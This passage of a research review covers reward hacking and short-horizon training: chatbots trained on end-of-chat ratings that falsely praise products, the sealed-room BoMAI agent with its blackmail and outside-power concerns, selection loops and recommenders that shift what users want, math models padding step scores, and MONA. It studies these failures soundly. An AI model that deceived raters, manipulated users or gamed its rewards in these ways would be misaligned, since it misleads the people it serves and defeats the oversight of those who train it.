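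The table gives the results for a chatbot based on the smaller Llama-2-7B. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the comparisons without one. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Average rating | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rated at the end of the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
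| PPO, rated after the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, rated at the end of the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, rated after the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative true reward (−1), so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. A chatbot that persuaded every customer not to buy would have scored much higher. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with another model, Llama-3-8B, in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

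The damage also extended beyond shopping. One part of the HaluEval test measures how well a model recognises invented answers to questions. After training on shopping conversations alone, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on this part fell from 57% to 50% when training used ratings from the end of the chat, and was 58% when it used hindsight feedback.

### What people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Half used the chatbot trained on ratings from the end of the chat, and half used the one trained with hindsight feedback. Participants rated their chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

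| Measure | Trained on ratings from the end of the chat | Trained with hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True reward | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. Afterwards, the first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the second's hardly changed. The study had many participants but only ten shopping scenarios, and participants chose from a few set questions with prepared answers. It is therefore better evidence of how people react to false claims than of how often such a chatbot would make them.

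### How hindsight changes the incentive

When the rating is given at the end of the chat, the chatbot can raise it by making the customer too optimistic about the purchase. With hindsight feedback, another model simulates the outcome without seeing the conversation, so a false claim cannot make the product look better once it arrives.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, the true reward after PPO training was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above −0.71.

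They also calculated how much a rater could misjudge the difference between two conversations after seeing N steps of consequences. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the consequences that the rater hasn't seen can change the difference by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The γ here is the weight the customer gives to later consequences and is separate from the discount factor used in training. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when N = 0, as with ordinary ratings. It drops to 1.1 at 20 steps and 0.05 at 50. The result assumes that raters correctly judge the outcomes they see, apart from random noise.

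N is the feedback horizon, the only horizon the experiment varied. A longer planning horizon would not have stopped the false claims, because the reward did not depend on what happened after the sale.

Developers could also give the chatbot a separate score after delivery. The planning horizon would then have to be long enough to link the false claim to the later complaint, so with myopic optimisation the complaint would have no effect on the claim. Hindsight feedback instead includes the later consequences in the score for the conversation itself, so training can account for them without a longer horizon.

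### The case against hindsight feedback

Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would not stop single-step hacking, such as telling users what they want to hear. But they object to using hindsight feedback to fix this, because it can reward multi-step schemes that the raters don't understand.

Suppose a chatbot sells a television and later answers the customer's questions about it. It recommends a set without 8K resolution and, after delivery, tells the customer that the picture is 8K. If the customer rates the recommendation after both conversations, training can reward a plan that depends on the later lie. An expert who rated the recommendation when it was made, using the list of features, would give it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step hacking return in one of their experiments when approval depended on simulated outcomes.

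This could not happen in the shopping experiment, because the chatbot did nothing more after the sale and the simulator had no access to the conversation. The experiment is good evidence that hindsight feedback reduces single-step hacking, but it cannot show whether the feedback encourages longer schemes. The risk would be greater if the feedback were based on real outcomes and the chatbot stayed in contact with the customer.

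For future systems more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to rate actions on their expected consequences and deal with single-step hacking in other ways. One is scalable oversight, which improves raters' ability to tell good behaviour from bad, for example with help from other AI systems. They argue that single-step hacking is often easier to detect than multi-step hacking. The people in the shopping study missed it and rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one until they learned the outcome. However, they couldn't see the list of features, and a rater with that list could have caught the false claim immediately.

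## Agents rewarded only within an episode

An episode can be much longer than a single chatbot response. If training never rewards an agent for what its actions lead to in later episodes, the agent can still learn long plans within an episode but has no reason to prepare a hack that would be rewarded in the next one. This should reduce its ability less than myopic optimisation would.

### An agent in a sealed room

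*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed a very strict version of this idea. Cohen and his colleagues worried about an extreme form of reward hacking, in which a highly capable agent takes control of the people and machines that supply its reward. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), would gain nothing by doing so.

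BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent plans to maximise its total reward over an episode with a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, every remaining step gets a reward of zero before the door opens. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Gaining power outside the room therefore cannot increase the reward the agent is maximising.

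Without the room, an agent could influence the outside world and benefit from doing so before the episode ended. The room has to block every known way for information to escape. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the work, suggests a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums in between. The paper says a country or a large company could easily afford this.

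### What the theorem guarantees

The room makes outside power useless to the agent, but the agent also has to learn this. BoMAI chooses its actions using whichever model of the world seems most probable given its experience. One model might predict the reward that the operator gives, while another might predict the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent using the second model might try to trick the operator into arranging the tampering.

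Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving models a lower initial probability the more memory they need during an episode. A model that can use ℓ memory cells during an episode, and unlimited memory for calculations between episodes, has an initial probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells starts out 1,024 times less probable. This favours models that leave the outside world frozen during an episode and update it afterwards.

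They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem states that

as β → 0, P(from some episode onwards, every model the agent uses is benign) → 1

Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one. They prove that, with enough experience, the agent's chosen model becomes almost perfectly accurate about the results of the agent's behaviour. They also prove that a strong enough penalty eventually keeps that model from using more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one. The agent must therefore end up with a benign model.

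A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor. In some episodes, the mentor chooses the agent's actions so that it can learn, and the agent asks for this help less and less often. Both results assume that the true description of the world is among the models the agent considers.

### Objections to the sealed room

Little evidence supports the assumption about memory. To test it, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network that scored above the median on each of ten standard reinforcement-learning tasks. Tasks with more variables generally needed larger networks. A task with two variables needed 20 units, while two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600, so something other than the number of variables must also affect the size needed. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that a better test would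 compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they have no theorem about that early period. BoMAI is also impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the entire world under a vast number of models.

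A stronger penalty makes the agent safer but may slow its learning. The theorem's upper limit on how much help the agent requests is inversely proportional to the true model's initial probability. If that model needs 100 cells of memory, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 makes it about 10³⁰ times less probable at the start, which raises the limit by the same factor. The agent might need far less help than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

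Even if everything works as intended, the agent can still hack its reward within an episode. The operator rewards answers that seem convincing, so the agent has an incentive to convince the operator whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people could later discover that an answer was bad and question the agent again, knowing more. They also suggest putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides, with both losing if the door opens early.

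Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten harm outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. They reply that the agent can cause harm only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. Their reply assumes that the operator can tell which of his later actions would be harmful, which may be difficult if the agent has misled him.

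### How selection brings later rewards back

BoMAI plans with a single stated objective, but practical training often adds an outer loop that compares several learners and keeps the best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this loop can favour behaviour that increases later rewards, even when each learner's own training ignores them.

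Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current step, while cooperating raises the next reward by 1. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. An agent trained with γ = 0 should always defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation here stands for any action that sacrifices reward now to change the agent's later situation, so the word does not imply better behaviour.

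The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval.

That last reward depends partly on what the learner did one step earlier. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, although no learner's own training gave cooperation credit for the later reward.

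Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The table continues their example, with selection after every step and no other training. When learners tie for last place, the lower-numbered one is ranked last.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a defector |
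| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | No change in behaviour |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | No change in behaviour |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a cooperator |

Defecting spreads at first because a new defector still benefits from its earlier cooperation. Once that benefit runs out, defectors fall behind and selection removes them. The outer loop never uses information from more than one step back, but it evaluates each learner in a situation that the learner's earlier behaviour created.

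In the experiments, each learner's own training pushed it towards defecting, while selection in the outer loop pushed it towards cooperating. Learners almost never failed the test without the outer loop but often failed with it, especially in large populations with frequent selection. Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess made the next target easier to predict.

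### Failures without an outer loop

Setting γ = 0 can fail even without selection among learners. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Here, the estimate came from the average reward that followed the action. The agent usually took the action with the higher estimate and otherwise chose at random.

Such an agent tends to repeat its last action, so its average rewards come mostly from repeated cooperation, which earns 0, and repeated defection, which earns −0.5. Cooperation can then look at least as good as defection, although defecting would earn more whichever action the agent took last. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the researchers chose a starting point that favoured cooperation, but some agents were still cooperating after longer runs of 50,000 steps.

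A discount factor of zero removes later rewards from the stated objective, but those rewards may still affect what the agent learns. To avoid this error, the learning method has to separate the effect of an action from the effect of the situation in which the agent usually takes it.

### Swapping environments between learners

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so selection no longer favours cooperating. This works fully only if there are more copies than steps between selections, so that no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

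Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In Q-learning, swapping prevented the failure in every run.

It didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news service. The service had ten types of user and ten types of article, and a neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in that type. Users became more likely to return if they liked what they saw, and less likely if they didn't. The network could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users.

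Krueger and colleagues compared 20 networks trained with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. At the same level of accuracy, selection was linked to larger changes when accuracy was above 60% and smaller changes when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit these changes.

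Swapping hardly reduced these changes, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the service diverge and come to need different recommendations. The same would probably be true of assistants that serve different people.

The researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how large these effects are in real services. It does show that a developer who checks only the training objective may miss an incentive. A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the most returning users also selects across episodes, even if it trained every version on single conversations. With only a few versions and rounds of testing, the selection pressure would probably be much weaker than in the experiments.

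### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender's episodes are linked through its users, because what they see today affects what they want tomorrow. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared far-sighted and myopic recommenders on simulated users. The far-sighted one, trained to maximise long-term engagement, drove users' preferences towards a single point. The myopic one pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. When users saw random recommendations, their preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way.

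The researchers scored each recommender on engagement and on how far it moved users' preferences from ones the researchers considered safe, such as those that developed under random recommendations. The far-sighted recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for moving preferences too far. Shortening the horizon therefore reduced the problem, but penalising the unwanted effect directly reduced it more.

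A myopic recommender has no incentive to change people for the sake of later clicks, or to avoid changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one gives a reward of −100, and each one after that gives 100. Only a system that looks at least three steps ahead gains by converting him. A myopic system leaves him alone, but if he becomes a believer for some other reason, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories because he now rates them highly.

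### Why no horizon is always safe

Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of a longer horizon:

- It allows the system to learn kinds of influence that take more steps.
- It leaves more time for the benefits of influence to outweigh the cost of achieving it.
- It can also reveal later costs that make influence a bad choice.

They proved a general result about the second effect for simple, deterministic problems in which influence permanently changes a person's preferences. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, the influence is always worthwhile over a sufficiently long horizon. The result assumes that the person's preferences at each moment determine the reward, as they do when a system is rewarded for clicks.

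Clickbait illustrates the third effect. Like the false claim of a finished task, it brings reward immediately but loses more later, in this case because readers come to trust the service less. Only a system that looks more than one step ahead can therefore learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could also lead a system to discover how to make people addicted.

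The same kind of influence can also be worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one of their examples, leaving the user alone yields a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user yields −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

| Steps counted | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
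| 11 | 11 | 25 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the better choice only for episodes of 6 to 15 steps. Shortening episodes from 50 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, while shortening them to 5 would not. To choose a safe length, developers need to know when the influence increases reward, which they are unlikely to know for a hack they haven't discovered.

Ending each episode at a fixed point also brings back clickbait, just as it brought back the false claim. With two-step episodes, the best policy is to show proper news first and clickbait on the last step, because the loss of trust comes in the next episode. A fixed boundary removes the incentive to prepare hacks for the next episode, but it also gives the agent an incentive to take actions whose harm comes after the current one ends.

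Carroll and colleagues also compared eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, including a myopic one. Every objective either encouraged undesirable influence in some example or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice.

### Memory across sessions

An assistant that saves notes about its users carries information from one episode to the next, but memory alone doesn't create an incentive to plan across episodes. BoMAI, for example, remembers every earlier episode and uses that knowledge only to maximise reward in the current one.

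The risk is greater if developers train an assistant over a series of sessions in which it reads its own earlier notes. Its past behaviour then affects its present reward, as in the prisoner's dilemma test. Suppose one version of the assistant records which kinds of flattery raise a user's ratings. That version will score higher in later sessions, so selection based on those scores will favour it, even if each session's training ignores the other sessions.

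Swapping could remove this advantage by starting each training session with notes written by a different learner. It would also remove the advantage of writing useful notes, such as a record of the user's allergies, because another learner would benefit from those too. Developers could instead give the assistant an approval reward as soon as it writes a note. The assistant could then learn to keep useful notes without credit for later sessions, if the overseer can tell notes about a user's needs from notes about how to manipulate the user.

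## Mathematical reasoning trained on step-by-step scores

A language model can write dozens of steps to solve a mathematics problem. Developers often reward only the final answer, which a program can check against the known one. A process reward model scores every step instead, so training can target the step that went wrong. Each response then receives one reward per step, so the language model can change the number of rewards by writing more or fewer steps.

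### How step scores add up

Process reward models usually learn from steps that people have labelled correct or incorrect. The most widely used collection, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels for 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*). The reward model learns to predict each label from the problem and the steps written so far. A step's credit is usually its own score plus all later scores, with each later score discounted by a factor of γ for every step that separates them. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes the version used in GRPO, a common training method, which gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. As with chatbots, developers usually set γ = 1.

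With γ = 1, a step that scores 0.9 adds 0.9 to the credit of every earlier step. A solution of five such steps has a return of 4.5, and one of fifty has a return of 45, even if the extra 45 steps contribute nothing to the solution. The model therefore gets a higher return by continuing than by finishing, as with the positive circuits in tasks that people train by key presses.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to pad its answers with filler steps. A correct final answer added 5 to the reward and each step added up to 1, so six filler steps scoring 0.9 each added more than a correct answer. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model began with short steps such as "Understand pattern" and later wrote "Step nothing", for a return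 of 146.42. The late filler steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but every positive score raised the total. Some responses ended in steps of a single word or emoji.

After one pass through the training problems, the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%. Training on correct final answers alone raised it to 30.6%.

### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up the scores is the main cause of this hacking. When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng and colleagues applied the same rule to training. If w is the worst step, the credit for step t is

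G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) when t ≤ w, and 0 when t > w

Existing software adds up rewards, so they adjusted the scores to make the sum come out as the minimum:

adjusted r_i = r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / (e^(−r_1/T) + … + e^(−r_n/T))

When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. They used T = 0.1 in training.

The table uses invented scores to compare the two rules on a wrong solution. It leaves out the comparison with other responses to the same problem, which training normally includes.

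| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 2. Outlines a plan | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3. Makes a calculation error | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 4. Gives the wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the first step even though the solution fails. Adding ten more restatements after that step, each scoring 0.9, would raise its credit from 0.8 to 9.8. If its credit were the minimum score instead, it would stay at −0.6.

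Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real response that had three planning steps followed by six solution steps. With γ = 1, the sum made the planning steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely. The minimum made every step less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.

The minimum limits how much reward can accumulate, but it doesn't shorten the planning horizon. In the table, the error in step 3 lowers the return for step 1 as much as for step 3, and it would do so even if fifty steps separated them. The comparison therefore tests two ways of combining rewards over the same horizon.

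### Results on three models

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, then trained three language models on about 8,000 problems. Some runs used only the reward model's step scores, some used only checkable rewards (1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise), and some combined step scores for all the problems with checkable rewards for a tenth of them.

Under the sum, training collapsed at update 25, with or without the checkable rewards. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Under the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. On one test, MATH-500, it matched the accuracy of training on checkable rewards with about 30% as many updates.

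The table shows average accuracy on the five tests, using the best saved version of each model.

| Language model | Before training | Checkable rewards | Step scores, minimum | Step scores, minimum, plus 10% checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination did best with all three models, but the result of 53.3% depends heavily on one small test. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the combination scored 82.5% and checkable rewards alone scored 60%, a difference of nine problems. That gap accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points between the averages. On the other four tests, the combination led by an average of only 0.6 points.

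### Planning without solving, and very short answers

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking:

- The model plans but doesn't solve the problem. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, one model listed seven steps and the identities to use, but never calculated anything. The sum encourages this when planning steps score higher than solution steps.
- The model writes the whole solution as one step. The software splits steps at blank lines, and the model learned to leave none. This happened when the researchers compared each response with the average score per step in other responses, which put responses with many steps at a disadvantage.
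- The model writes nothing useful, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The process reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so it can give this a high score without knowing that no solution will follow.

Empty and irrelevant responses were the most common hack when training used only step scores and the minimum. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plotted, the hacking began at update 270. They consider such hacking inevitable with reward models of this design.

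Using the minimum also favours short responses, because adding a step can never raise the lowest score and may reduce it, whereas a sum encourages extra steps whenever their scores are positive. In the invented example, stopping after the plan would give a minimum of 0.8 instead of −0.6, which would beat even a correct solution whose lowest step score was 0.7. A shorter planning horizon would not prevent an empty response, since its reward comes immediately.

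Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, repeated the minimum-based training, with three runs per setting. They also trained their process reward model on PRM800K, but built it from a different language model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began producing empty or very short responses within 50 updates, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so after several hundred. Adding checkable rewards for 10% of the problems did not reliably delay the hacking, and in one case the hacking started earlier. The benefit Cheng and colleagues found may therefore depend on the reward model.

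Gadetsky and colleagues then tried a process reward model trained on a language model's estimates of where solutions first go wrong, rather than on human labels. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training on its scores with no sign of hacking, but Qwen2.5-7B started hacking at around update 100 by writing one sensible opening step and stopping. Examples of such responses scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

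To find out why the hacks differed, they labelled PRM800K with the new model's judgements and trained an ordinary process reward model on those labels. The empty responses disappeared, but Qwen2.5-7B learned to put a complete solution into one long step. So the type of hack depended largely on the labels, although every run used the minimum.

Checkable rewards can also reinforce unwanted behavior. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while keeping the checkable rewards. At update 361, the model began producing long, highly repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, so they earned the full checkable reward. Training collapsed four updates later.

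### Averages can be hacked too

Rahman and colleagues tested other rewards with a fixed maximum. Their process reward model writes out its reasoning before it judges each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps judged correct and 60% to the verdict. The language model responded by splitting simple operations into many tiny steps. If one of four steps is wrong, 75% are correct, but splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises the share to 95%.

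Another design divided each step's score by the number of steps. A correct step in a five-step solution earned 0.2, while a solution written as a single step earned 1, so the model learned to write one step. When the researchers set no format rules, models also added an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The reward model evaluated that problem instead and gave a perfect score.

Using the verdict alone worked better than mixing it with the share of correct steps. It led to an average accuracy of 41.1% on three tests, compared with 38% for checkable rewards. The best design reached 44.0%. It also used the verdict, but gave credit or blame only to steps whose individual judgements agreed with it. Even this design encouraged the model to split steps unless the researchers penalised extra ones.

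Another remedy is to use step scores only early in training, when they help most. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents that kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a final result, much like the models that planned without solving. Their step rewards rose while their results got worse after update 30. Lowering the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

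### What a lower discount factor would do

None of these experiments lowered γ, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have rarely explored values other than 1 for language models. A simple calculation shows the likely effect for rewards like those of Gao, Xu and colleagues. Suppose every step scores 0.9, a correct answer adds 5, and γ applies once per step. A model that is ready to answer gets a return of 5.9 if it answers now, or 0.9 + 5.9γ if it writes a filler step first. Answering now gives the higher return when γ is below about 0.85.

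The drawback of discounting, as with chatbots, is that early steps get a weaker signal from the final result. At γ = 0.84, the first step of a ten-step solution gets only 21% of the credit for a correct answer. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) objects to discounting for this reason.

Training software usually applies γ to each token, which creates a loophole for short steps. If an ordinary step has 50 tokens, a γ of 0.84 per step is about 0.9965 per token. A four-token filler step then discounts later rewards by only 1.4%. A long run of such steps, each scoring just 0.13, would be worth about 9 and still beat the correct answer. A length limit would cap the filler, but the 8,192 tokens Cheng and colleagues allowed would leave room for about 2,000 of these steps.

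### Scoring each step alone

The closest test of a shorter horizon is a method called Delta, which Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced. It replaces each step's score with that score minus the next step's. Added up from step k onwards, the later scores cancel:

(r_k − r_(k+1)) + (r_(k+1) − r_(k+2)) + … + r_(n−1) = r_k

Each step before the last gets its own process score plus the reward for a correct final answer, and the last step gets only the final-answer reward. The process scores, which can be wrong, therefore have a planning horizon of one step, while the final-answer reward, which can be checked, counts in full for every step.

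The researchers compared Delta with Clip, which subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. Good steps then earn nothing and bad ones lose reward, so adding filler steps does not increase the total reward, even over a long horizon. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, first when it always chose the most likely next token, then when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

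| Reward | Most likely tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Delta prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy, but so did Clip, which keeps the full horizon. Any improvement over rewarding only correct answers was small. Across six models, using Delta and Clip together changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 0.9 points with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points with random sampling.

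Delta also leaves a small incentive to delay the answer. The last step earns no process score, so writing another intermediate step can always earn up to 1 point more than finishing. This gain does not accumulate in the credit for earlier steps, and in these experiments it was small compared with the 5 points for a correct answer.

All the Delta runs included the reward for correct answers. Without it, training would favour whichever next step scored highest, such as one that restates the problem. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where nobody can check the answer, which is where developers depend most on a learned reward.

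Evidence from another setting suggests that reward hacking would continue. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the reward model predicts how likely an action is to lead to eventual success, and training compares pairs of responses by this prediction instead of adding up later scores. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together, so disagreement between them could not be used to detect the hacking.

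### Rewarding progress between steps

A step's reward can be the change in the chance of reaching the right answer, P_t − P_(t−1), where P_t is the chance after step t. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) shows that these rewards add up to the final chance of success minus the initial one. If the chance starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the steps earn 0.2, 0 and 0.4, for a total of 0.6. Filler steps earn nothing because they don't change the chance of success.

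Unlike Delta, this reward keeps the full planning horizon when γ = 1, since the credit for each step includes all later progress. It also depends on accurate estimates. If a learned model supplies them, a response can still earn too much reward by ending in a way the model overrates.

Giving credit only for immediate progress can leave too little to learn from. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewarded each step by how much it changed average accuracy. Most steps received no reward, because a correct conclusion often depends on several steps that have no measurable effect individually. The researchers therefore looked a limited number of steps ahead for a significant change in accuracy and credited the current step with a discounted share of it.

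## Two-step language-model tasks trained one step at a time

In the mathematics experiments, Delta limited the step scores to a one-step horizon but still gave every step full credit for a correct final answer. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gives a step no credit for any later reward, even one that a program can check. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on two language-model tasks with two steps each. In the main comparisons, MONA and the method it was compared with used the same rewards and differed only in whether the first step also got credit for the second step's reward. A difference in the results is therefore much stronger evidence about the planning horizon than it would be if the rewards had changed too.

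### Replacing later rewards with approval

Let r_i be the reward for action i. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses that action to maximise the expected discounted return, r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) and so on to the end of the episode. Myopic optimisation keeps only r_i, so useful preparation earns no credit. MONA makes up for this with an approval reward, A_i, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, and maximises

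r_i + A_i

The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model, and can take as long as it needs. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that judging an action could take a whole research project. The main restriction is that the approval must not depend on what the action actually led to. To train a language model this way, the researchers cut each recorded run into one-step episodes and applied a standard training algorithm to them.

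They also proved two results about how capable a MONA agent can be. If A_i is the return that the best policy would collect from the next state onwards, then r_i + A_i is the full value of taking action i and acting perfectly afterwards, so an agent with a one-step horizon finds the best policy. If A_i is instead the return an expert would collect from the next state onwards, the agent picks the best action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. Its policy then earns at least as much as the expert's from every state, so MONA can do better than imitating the expert.

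Both results measure success by the reward r, which may be wrong. If someone calculated the ideal approval from a flawed r, MONA would learn the same multi-step hacks as ordinary training. MONA's protection comes from an overseer who sees no value in the first step of a hack.

### Which later events the agent has a reason to control

An agent has an incentive to control something if it could do better on its objective by setting that thing directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown how to find such incentives in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The incentive exists if and only if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising.

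Theorem 3.1 of Farquhar and colleagues applies this test to both kinds of training. Write s_i for the state that action a_i immediately affects. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from s_i and r_i to the end of the episode, because for every later reward r_j there is a path

a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_j → r_j

A MONA agent has an incentive to control only s_i, r_i and A_i. Its action still affects later states, but the rewards those states lead to are not part of its objective for that action.

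The approval is part of the objective, so the agent can still gain by making an action look more useful than it is, but it gains nothing now by preparing to deceive the overseer at a later step. The theorem also describes only what training rewards. If developers trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward, later rewards would again affect which behavior is selected, as they did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with an outer loop.

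### Writing tests and then a program

The agent in both tasks was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the coding task, it read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model scored each test:

- 1 if the input was valid and the expected output correct
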